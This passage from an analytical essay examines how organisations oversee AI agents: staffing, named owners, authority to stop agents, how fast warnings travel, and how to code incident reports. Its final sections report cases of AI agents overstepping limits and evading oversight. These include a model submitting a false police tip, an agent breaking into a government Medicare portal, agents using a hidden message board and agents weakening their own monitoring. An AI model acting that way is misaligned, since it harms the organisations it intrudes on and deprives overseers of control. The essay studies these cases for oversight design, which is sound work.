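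Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known about the blocked filters for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, and even the presidential commission, which identified systemic problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

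Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so her article does not show how often this happens. Some operators also deserve part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver watched a television programme on her phone. According to TechDispatch, US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was watching the road.

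The owner claim carries the same danger. A hospital could name a junior manager as the agent's owner, give her no budget and no say over its access, and blame her when it fails. The hospital would still pass a check for named owners. A better check would test whether she can act on each thing she answers for. If that includes the agent's access, she must be able to cut it off. If it includes the agent's retirement, she must be able to end the contract or get someone to end it.

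*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own state (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The operators at Three Mile Island had the means to intervene but did not know enough to see when they should.

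In four workshops, Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had graded students' answers. The participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout of the answers for a return to old grading habits. A discharge coordinator who used to book discharges by hand may likewise redo an agent's bookings.

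Participants wanted to know what their role was, how the AI reached its decisions and where it was weak, and they wanted to do something worthwhile and talk to other overseers. Two groups designed a screen with no accept button for individual answers, so that nobody would feel they had to judge every one, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a theory of work design, in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. For a discharge coordinator, this might mean choosing which bookings to examine, hearing what happened to the patients whose discharge she stopped, and having a limit on how long she keeps watch.

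Some participants wanted the AI to appear as a colleague who could share responsibility with them. This might make the job less lonely, but it is risky. A hospital cannot hold software to account, and Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. The study was small and did not measure whether clearer roles helped anyone catch more errors.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the provider of a high-risk AI system and the deployer, the organisation using it. In the text published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and halt them in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar means. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason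 to think that using a system as instructed creates certain risks, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital could therefore run an existing high-risk agent for more than three years before either article applies.

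These duties will not apply to many agents. The amended Act narrows the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether much of the AI in utilities counts as high-risk. A system intended only for automation, convenience or more efficient service no longer qualifies. A utility's agent for scheduling repair crews might well not qualify, although a bad schedule can leave a dangerous fault unrepaired. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, and the United States has its own rules on autonomous weapons.

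Where the Act does apply, it supports the authority claim more than the owner claim. An overseer who needs permission to stop the system arguably lacks the "necessary authority", but the Act leaves deployers free to organise oversight, and a hospital might argue that a quick call to a manager is enough. The duties fall on the deployer as an organisation, and neither article requires one named person to answer for the system. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows reporting lines but probably not who may stop an agent at night.

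The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is voluntary, but it covers ownership in more detail. It warns that agents can start extra tasks, create further agents and pass work along chains that operators cannot see. Their logs are long and repetitive, and the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, investigators may never establish which one caused the error. This is a good reason to name an owner in advance, who answers for the result even if nobody can trace the cause.

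The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want organisations to write into policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents, having staff regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and blocking any agent not on it. This would catch the departed doctor's note-taker if it needed the hospital's permission to connect. The agencies say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They want people to be able to interrupt an agent during a task, but they do not say that the person watching should be free to do so without permission. An institution that wants both a named owner and a right for front-line staff to stop an agent will have to combine the two sets of rules and add some of its own.

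Only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate structures for governing their AI agents, according to a figure from the consultancy Gartner quoted in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell.

### When authority has to move

Fixed roles seem to conflict with one of the main findings about high-reliability organisations, that in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Suppose a pharmacist notices that the discharge agent has been ordering the wrong dose of a blood thinner. She understands the danger better than the discharge coordinator, but she is not in the table of roles.

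One reply is that roles stay clear when authority moves, as long as everyone knows the rule for moving it. The flight deck supports this, because every sailor starts the shift knowing the rule for halting operations. The hospital could likewise let any pharmacist who suspects a dosing error block the agent's medicine orders on all wards until the owner and the chief pharmacist agree to lift the block.

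The reply is empty if people can invent the rule afterwards, because almost any behaviour fits some rule. A rule defines a clear role only if it states in advance what triggers the transfer of authority, who receives it, what they may do with it and when it ends. If a policy only requires staff to defer to the expert, the pharmacist and the coordinator can still disagree about which of them is the expert.

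Clear roles help oversight only if the rules put the right to stop an agent near the people who can see the problem. The dispatcher at Cerro Grande knew his role exactly, but at three in the morning it only allowed him to wait for his supervisor. The Polish managers were equally clear when they banned overrides.

Rules work less well for repairs than for stopping, because nobody can list every fault in advance, so an institution has to leave room for people to improvise. But the Three Mile Island accident showed that improvising alone can be dangerous, and so can shutting something off. The operators' worst mistake was to switch off pumps that the reactor needed. The right to stop an agent without permission should therefore cover halts that the institution has already tested. A hospital, for example, could pause its discharge agent on a quiet day, check that existing bookings hold, and see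 whether the night staff know whom to call.

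## How fast must a warning reach someone who can act?

A hospital can test its pause button, tell the night staff whom to call, and still stop the agent too late. The time claim is that oversight fails more often where an agent can do lasting harm before a warning reaches someone who can stop the agent. The warning claim is that oversight fails more often where earlier near misses or objections went unreported or unanswered.

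Suppose an agent that manages operating lists starts giving the wrong patients' slots to other hospitals. It gives away three a minute, and the hospital cannot get them back. A clerk notices after three minutes and spends two more making sure. If she is allowed to pause the agent herself, it stops after giving away 3 × 5 = 15 slots. If only a manager is allowed to pause it, she needs another 20 minutes to reach him, and he needs five to understand the problem and log in. By then 30 minutes have passed, and the agent has given away 90 slots.

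The same arithmetic gives a speed limit for the agent. If the hospital can tolerate six wrong transfers and its warnings take 30 minutes, the agent should make no more than one transfer every five minutes. Supporters of the design explanation would say that capping the agent's speed is easier than getting managers to answer the phone at night. That may be right for this agent, although the cap would cut it to a fifteenth of its old speed. If the hospital cannot accept even one wrong transfer, no warning route is short enough, and the agent has to ask before each transfer.

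Average times are misleading. If a warning takes five minutes on three shifts out of four and an hour on the fourth, the average is just under 19 minutes, but on the slow shift the agent gives away 180 slots before the warning arrives.

### From a sign to a fallback

Escalation starts when a warning sign appears. Someone has to notice it, decide to speak up and reach the right person, who has to act and then keep the work going in some other way.

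The sign might be a burst of cancellations or a call from a puzzled patient. If the clerk in the example took an hour to notice it instead of three minutes, the agent would give away 186 slots even if she could pause it herself, and 261 if she had to go through the manager. Letting her pause the agent herself would save 75 slots, and an alarm that alerted her within three minutes would save 171.

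People who notice a problem also have to decide that it is worth somebody else's time. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a review of how hospitals respond to deteriorating patients, separates failures to detect abnormal signs from failures to record them and failures to act on them. Escalation can be slow even when everyone is willing. *Rapid response systems* describes the traditional medical hierarchy, in which staff pass a problem up through levels of seniority, as a process that can take hours or even days.

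Patients still need operations while the agent is paused, so somebody has to do its work by hand. Institutions forget this last step most easily. Suppose the agent handles 60 bookings an hour and the clerks on duty can handle 20. A three-hour pause would leave 120 of 180 bookings undone, and the hospital should decide beforehand which third to handle first. The clerks also need a current list that they can open without the agent, and a record of jobs it left half finished, such as a patient removed from one list and not yet added to another. Google Cloud has recommended grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse a whole group at once, which would help with half-finished jobs.

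### What would count against the claims

Once someone raises a warning, it clearly has to reach a person who can act before the harm occurs, but it is less clear how often slow warnings are the real problem. A hospital could find out by planting errors and varying only how quickly a clerk can reach the duty manager. On some randomly chosen shifts the manager would carry a dedicated phone, and on others the clerk would go through the switchboard. The clerk would need the manager's permission to act on both kinds of shift, so that the test measures the effect of delay and not of lack of authority. If teams stopped about as many errors in time on both, that would count against the claim that slow warnings are often the problem. This could happen because clerks rarely noticed the errors, or because they had found a quicker way round the official route.

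The warning claim is harder to test, because almost any accident investigation turns up an earlier warning, and nobody counts the ignored warnings that came to nothing. A fairer test would start before the accidents. An institution with many agents could randomly choose half of its teams and promise them a reply and, where possible, a fix within a week of every minor report. The other half would keep the usual process, and serious reports would get an urgent response everywhere. After a year, independent reviewers would count undetected harmful actions from the agents' logs rather than from reports, since teams that get replies will probably report more. If both halves had as many of these actions, answering minor reports would not appear to improve safety.

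### Emergency teams and the calls that never came

Hospitals have run a large trial of something similar, the medical emergency team, which brings intensive care skills to the bedside. Patients who have a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward often show signs of trouble for hours beforehand. Ward staff can call the team without first going through the hierarchy, either when a patient meets a fixed criterion, such as a pulse above 140, or when they are seriously worried for any other reason.

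*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) reports the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team while the other 11 continued as usual. After four months of preparation, the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months. Hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. But 5.31 patients per 1,000 in the hospitals with the team had at least one of the three outcomes, against 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). None of the three outcomes differed significantly on its own.

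The hospitals built a faster route for warnings and staff used it, but patients were not measurably safer. This suggests that a faster route is not enough on its own.

The MERIT trial is a weaker test of the time claim than it looks, though, because staff often didn't call the team. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. If a prompt call prevented a third of bad outcomes, calling for 30% of the patients who needed it would reduce the total by only 10%. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* also notes that MERIT had too few hospitals, and too much variation between them, for adequate statistical power. The choice of outcomes weakened the test further, because most of the combined total consisted of admissions to intensive care, and a team that finds a very sick patient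 may be right to send them there.

*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009) reanalysed the trial's data to test whether early calls mattered. Each 10% increase in the proportion of calls that were early was associated with 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. Intensive care admissions and the combined total showed no such pattern. The results support the time claim less strongly than they appear to, because the link is partly built into the measure. A call counted as early if it did not involve an arrest or a death, so a hospital with few arrests for any reason would also have a high proportion of early calls.

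*The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on delay, from about 4,000 medical emergency team calls in Bern. Each hour between a patient's first abnormal signs and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days, which compounds to about 19% over six hours. The researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, but staff may be slower to call for patients whose decline is harder to recognise.

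*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* reviews research on why hospital staff don't call the rapid response team, including an Australian study of missed calls at four hospitals. Of the staff involved, 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria for a call and 76% were "quite" or "very" concerned. Their most common reason for not calling was that they felt the ward had the situation under control. In a Brazilian hospital covered by the same review, about a fifth of patients got the team late, and doctors were late more often than nurses (29% against 18%). *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar overall rate in Portugal, 22%.

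The doctors' figure suggests that skill doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since capable people have more reason to think they can cope alone. A clerk who is good at fixing an agent's mistakes could keep fixing them for an hour before calling anyone.

Longer preparation may help. The study of surgical patients covered one hospital that had prepared for 12 months. The hospital had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, more than five times MERIT's rate, and the study reported lower long-term mortality. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) found an improvement across Melbourne's hospitals once teams had been running for two years. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, and ILCOR, the international committee that reviews resuscitation research, still considers it uncertain whether these systems improve outcomes.

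### Stopping the line

In a Toyota factory, any worker who sees a defect can stop the assembly line. Executives from Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, saw this in Japan and set up a version for their own staff in 2002. Any employee who thinks a patient has been or could be harmed can raise a Patient Safety Alert. A senior executive, rather than the employee's supervisor, responds and can halt a procedure or take someone off duty while the hospital investigates.

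Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, an admiring account, also describes the early difficulties. Mistakes in health care are so common that executives feared they "would never get the line started again", so they accepted alerts only about significant events. But staff and executives disagreed about what was significant, and the arguments delayed repairs. In 2005 the hospital opened the system to every safety concern and sorted alerts by severity. About 1% were red, meaning a serious or life-threatening danger, and 8% were orange. The rest were slips and nuisances, such as a faulty lift, that needed fixing but did not justify stopping treatment.

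Staff were slow to use the alert system. Some had reported problems before and seen nothing happen, and others feared that colleagues would shun them. Attitudes changed after a nurse refused to start chemotherapy because the patient had not had two required tests. The doctor told her to go ahead. She phoned the head of cancer services, who took her side. The doctor then rang her and shouted at her. The head of cancer services raised an alert about the doctor, and the hospital took him off duty during the investigation. Executives thanked the nurse in person, and the story spread quickly.

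Virginia Mason's alert system had been running for two years when Mary McClinton, a patient being treated for a brain aneurysm, died because a doctor unknowingly injected her with antiseptic instead of dye. Both were clear liquids in identical bowls. Some staff had previously wondered whether this arrangement was safe but had not reported it. This fits the warning claim, although other hospitals used the same bowls and presumably had staff with the same doubts. The remedy favours the design explanation, because Virginia Mason put the antiseptic on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. The two explanations are compatible here, since an alert about the bowls could have led to the swabs before anyone died.

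Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that staff had raised 50,000 alerts by September 2014 and that liability claims fell by 74% between 2005 and 2015. These figures are not compared with those of other hospitals, and Virginia Mason had also begun apologising to harmed patients and paying their extra costs, which may have prevented lawsuits.

In 2016 a surprise inspection by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, found that Virginia Mason fell short of 29 standards and that a condition there "posed a threat to patients", according to *Joint Commission denies Virginia Mason full accreditation after discovering safety issues* in Becker's Hospital Review. One of the standards concerned the labelling of medicines and solutions, the same weakness that had killed McClinton. The hospital regained full accreditation within months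 and, according to Becker's Hospital Review, attributed most of the problems to its dialysis unit. Still, an alert system can collect only the hazards that people notice, and they stop noticing those they walk past every day.

Someone must also be available to answer the warning. PeaceHealth, another American hospital group, has trained nearly 100 staff to answer its stop-the-line calls alongside their normal jobs. One of them took a call just after three on a Sunday morning. The dispatcher at Cerro Grande decided to wait for his supervisor at the same hour of the morning.

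### Why more reports can be good news

Virginia Mason's nurses had lacked what is usually called psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. The term comes from Edmondson (1999), *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*.

The idea grew out of Edmondson's earlier finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. Investigators looked for drug errors over six months by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports, and a survey asked staff about their managers and colleagues. Detected errors had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected.

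Edmondson suspected that good units were simply more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked them by openness, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, and 0.31 (not significant) for errors that also turned up in the charts. This pattern fits her explanation, but with eight units the gap could be chance. She acknowledges that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so the study does not show that open units are safer.

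Later, she and Anita Tucker followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals known for good nursing. Each nurse had a problem about once an hour, usually a missing drug, supply or piece of information. In 93% of cases the nurse found a quick fix and carried on. Nurses also mentioned the problem to someone who might be able to deal with its cause in only 7% of cases. They were experienced and dedicated, but they had no time to chase causes and thought it rude to bother busy colleagues. A clerk who quietly corrects an agent's same wrong booking every morning is likewise doing her job well, but her corrections don't fix the agent.

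Suppose an agent at a clinic causes 100 near misses a month, of which staff report 20. The manager starts answering every report, staff begin to report 60% of near misses, and the resulting repairs cut the true number to 80. Reports rise from 20 to 48 even though the clinic has become safer. An executive who saw only the reports would think the agent was getting worse, and one who rewarded clinics for low counts would encourage them to report less. The Seattle press nearly made this mistake after McClinton's death, when it noted that Virginia Mason had reported more adverse events than other large hospitals in the city. A state official pointed out that Virginia Mason was generally more conscientious about reporting them.

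A rising count of reported errors can mean that the agent is getting worse, that staff are reporting more of its errors, or both. Planted errors help to distinguish these causes, because the institution knows how many it planted. If staff report a growing share of them, at least some of the rise comes from better reporting.

### When the agent asks

An agent can also start the escalation itself, by pausing and asking for a human decision. Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that people decide at fixed points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's framework for AI agents names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any limit the user has set. For the operating-list agent, moving a patient within the same week might need no approval, while giving a slot to another hospital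 always would.

Fixed checkpoints do not depend on an agent recognising when it is unsure. For example, software outside the agent can hold every transfer to another hospital. Agents also ask when they are unsure, and Anthropic's usage data show that its coding agent does so more often as tasks get more complex. This is useful but cannot replace fixed checkpoints, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

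The hard part is choosing how often an agent should stop and ask for review. Suppose an agent performs 600 actions a day, six of them harmful. If it asks more often, overseers see more of the six harmful actions but read each request less carefully.

| Requests a day | Harmful actions among them | Share that overseers catch | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
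| 10 | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |

The middle row is best, even though one harmful action never reaches a person. The best point depends on how quickly attention falls and how well the triggers pick out the dangerous actions. An institution can measure both by planting errors.

The Singapore group also favours relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but proving reliability takes longer than it seems. If overseers have checked 300 transfers at random and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad transfers could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At three transfers a minute, that would be nearly two bad transfers an hour.

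Someone has to decide what happens when a request for approval goes unanswered. If the action is irreversible, the safe rule is usually that the agent should not act without approval. But delaying an order for an urgent drug becomes more dangerous with time, so the request should have a deadline and go to a second person well before it.

### When stopping does harm

The previous section's 2% threshold for pausing an agent is based on the assumption that the harm would be 49 times as bad as a needless pause. The threshold is higher where a needless pause does more damage.

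On a hospital ward, an agent might adjust the rate of an insulin drip, and stopping the drip could itself endanger the patient. If a wrong dose is four times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a 20% chance that the dose is wrong, and a nurse who halts the drip at the first odd reading will do more harm than good. In a water utility's control room, halting an agent partway through a sequence could leave a pump running against a closed valve. In an air defence post, the crew risks letting a missile through if it halts the system and shooting down an airliner if it doesn't. If those outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

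People who want front-line staff to stop agents freely can answer that these arguments are against complete shutdowns, and that there are safer ways to stop. The nurse could hold the insulin drip at the last rate a doctor approved, rather than cut it off, and call the doctor. The utility could finish or reverse the current step before handing the pumps to its operators. An air defence crew could hold fire on one doubtful target while the system goes on tracking the rest. If a stop like these does a tenth as much harm as shutting everything down, the threshold falls from 50% to about 9%. IBM's researchers have proposed a similar series of escalating steps for software agents, from limiting how often the agent may act to shutting it down permanently.

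The cautious side is still right that a partial stop needs a working fallback, and that the people taking over need to have practised it. A crew that has seen twenty false stops will also be slower to believe the next warning. Virginia Mason's experience doesn't settle the matter, because few of its alerts required anyone to halt treatment.

In air defence there may be no time for escalation. A crew with 20 seconds to decide cannot consult a commander, so the commander has to specify beforehand which targets the system may never engage without a person's approval, and what it should do if the crew does not answer. Holding fire is the obvious default if the target might be an airliner, but it could be a worse mistake than firing if a missile is seconds from hitting a crowded ship.

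## What can a reported incident prove about an organisation?

Experiments with planted errors would be the best test of the six claims, but hospitals, utilities and armed forces have published few, if any, that involve AI agents. Most evidence about agents consists of reports that something went wrong. Such a report can show how one failure happened, but it can rarely show that the organisation's staffing, roles or escalation made failure more likely. Readers who already believe a claim will tend to find support for it in the report.

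### Coding an incident

A fair check takes the claims one at a time and gives each a code.

| Code | When it applies | Example for the owner claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | The weakness was present and helped cause the failure, or its absence helped staff prevent one | The agent's owner had left, nobody took over, and the agent used access it should have lost |
| Contradicts | Oversight failed although the weakness was absent, or worked although it was present | A named owner checked the agent's access every week, and staff still missed the harm |
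| Silent | The report has nothing on the feature, or does not connect it to the outcome | The report describes only what the agent did |

A report that doesn't mention a factor can't support a claim about it. If a report on a deleted waiting list doesn't mention staffing, the team may have been overworked, or clerks with little else to do may have been watching the screen. Many wards are short of staff on any given day, so a report that a ward was two nurses short supports the workload claim only if someone missed the agent's action because of the queue. Each claim is about what happens "more often", so one contradicting case counts against it but doesn't refute it.

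The design explanation needs its own code because it can be true alongside a claim. Assessing it means asking whether tighter permissions, a clearer screen or a delay between steps would have prevented the harm with the same staff, and whether more overseers, a named owner or a faster route for warnings would have prevented it with the same system. If only the system changes would have prevented the harm, the design explanation fits better than the claims. If the organisational changes would have prevented it too, the design explanation and the claims fit equally well. In some cases the two can't be separated. For example, an agent may have had too much access because nobody was responsible for removing it, and then the owner claim and the design explanation are both right about the same permission.

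### Who records incidents?

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that groups reports, mostly from the press, under numbered incidents. One entry covers only an Anthropic model's unprompted posting of details of a security exploit on public websites. The editors left out the model's escape from its test environment because testers had told it to escape. They drew this distinction carefully, but the entry relies on Anthropic's own description of the model, so it provides no independent evidence of who was monitoring it.

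The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers a much wider range of events. One entry, *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026), is about a chatbot that answered a hypothetical question by justifying killing a person. According to the entry's AI-written summary, no actual harm occurred. Counting entries without reading them would give this conversation the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

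The US Food and Drug Administration has collected reports on medical devices for decades. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The agency warns that these reports cannot show how often a device fails, since many events go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device. US law does not treat software that only manages appointments as a medical device, so the reporting system would not normally cover an agent that rearranges outpatient clinics.

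A newer scheme may cover part of this gap. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Health care providers can use it to report risks from AI. A hospital knows who was on duty and who could stop the agent, which a manufacturer often does not know. Hospitals' reports will help to test the six claims only if they include those details.

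AI developers have published some of the most detailed accounts of agents going wrong, mostly from their own tests. In these cases the developer was responsible for oversight, and no hospital or utility was running the agent. Two disclosures from 2026 are still useful for trying out the codes.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" in the form and submitted it with the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

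Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip and that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The article does not give the date when Anthropic found out.

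Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

On these accounts, all six claims get the code "silent". The 81 days between the tip and the call to the police don't support the time claim, which is about how long a warning takes to reach someone who can stop the agent. The model sent the form in a single step, and there is no sign that anyone had raised a warning by then. The spam label doesn't count as successful oversight either, because the police were not overseeing the agent and did not know it existed.

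The design explanation fits better. The model could submit forms on live websites, and its instructions were to perform tasks on pages that nobody had chosen. Blocking submissions would have prevented the tip without any change in staff. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which also supports the design explanation. But a remedy is weak evidence of a cause, because companies also choose remedies for being quick. Anthropic is also changing the model's training, and it attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This third explanation concerns the model rather than the permissions or the people.

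### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. (Australia's prime minister gave the date as 18 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).) OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

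Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after the email.

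| | False tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Detection by the developer | No date in Fortune's account | By 12 August |
| Notification of those affected | 7 October | 10 September |
| Days from event to notification | 81 | 83 |

In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, summarises this as an admission that OpenAI had bungled its response.

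This case has more details that a coder could mistake for supporting evidence. The billions of runs don't by themselves support the workload claim, which is about items that need a person's judgement, because software can filter out most of a log before anyone reads it. The timeline doesn't show how many runs were waiting for a human reviewer in June. The email to a general address suggests that OpenAI had no better contact at Services Australia, not that the agent lacked an owner inside OpenAI. The unread message would fit the time claim very well if the agent had still been in the portal, but the agent had been gone for almost three months.

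The claim about warnings comes closest. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission. But Axios reported those signs in connection with a different break-in, and it isn't clear that acting on them would have kept this agent out of the portal.

| | False tip | Medicare portal | What a coder might mistake for support |
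|---|---|---|---|
| Workload claim | Silent | Silent | A review of billions of runs |
| Practice claim | Silent | Silent | Nothing |
| Owner claim | Silent | Silent | An email to a general address |
| Authority claim | Silent | Silent | Nothing |
| Time claim | Silent | Silent | Notification after 81 and 83 days |
| Warning claim | Silent | Silent | Signs of unauthorised internet use in May |
| Design explanation | Fits better | Fits at least as well | |

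Design flaws explain the Medicare case at least as well as any claim about the organisation, because the agent ran without its usual safeguards and the portal let strangers send instructions to the server without a password. Fixing either flaw would have prevented the break-in. Someone watching the agent at the time might also have prevented it, but the timeline does not show whether anyone was.

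A lenient coder could have scored four of the six claims as supported by the Medicare case alone. Under strict coding, neither incident provides evidence on any of the six, although both are well documented. The published accounts describe what the agents did and when people found out, but contain very little about who was on duty, what they knew or what they were allowed to stop.

### What incident reports leave out

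More detailed reports would still leave out the deployments that went well. Suppose hospitals run 1,000 agents and ten of them cause serious harm, seven of which had no named owner. The ten incident reports would be the same whether 700 of the 1,000 agents had no owner or only 200 did. If 700 had no owner, the rate of serious harm is 1% with or without one. If 200 had no owner, the rates are 3.5% without an owner and about 0.4% with one, and owners appear to matter a great deal.

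Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is one of the few incident reports that give a total number of cases. It covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. It reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). That rate is for one model in one exercise with its cyber safeguards off, so it cannot be applied to hospitals. It is also a proportion of agent runs, whereas testing the six claims requires a count of organisations.

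Selective reporting can reverse a comparison. Suppose 500 agents have owners and 500 do not. The agents with owners cause 10 failures and the others cause 20, but owners look harder for failures, so hospitals report eight of the 10 and only five of the 20. A reader relying on these reports would conclude that owners make things worse, although the agents with owners failed half as often.

Developers' incident totals also depend on how hard they search, so a company that never looked would have a cleaner record. Android Authority reported that Anthropic found its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a fourth break-in, from January.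 Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, bringing the total to four. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Companies also choose what to publish. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had been posting on a German wiki, and that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers inferred that OpenAI had probably found out and shut the agents down, but the company apparently did not disclose the episode. OpenAI has reported other cases, in which agents weakened the company's monitoring of them.

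Hindsight distorts how people read even a complete report. OpenAI's most serious known incident of the summer was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The main part of the attack began on 8 July, according to Fortune (2026). Knowing about the attack makes the alert look like an obvious warning, so to judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had led to nothing that month.

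Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they were trained to look for. Anthropic's reports on the break-ins, which it calls "alignment assessments", are about what the model was trying to do. A security engineer might study the same logs and find a misconfigured network, while a researcher on high-reliability organisations might interview the staff and find a tired team, and all three could be right. It helps to write down beforehand what would count as support for each explanation, and to have two people code each report separately and compare their answers.

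### Which cases are worth more?

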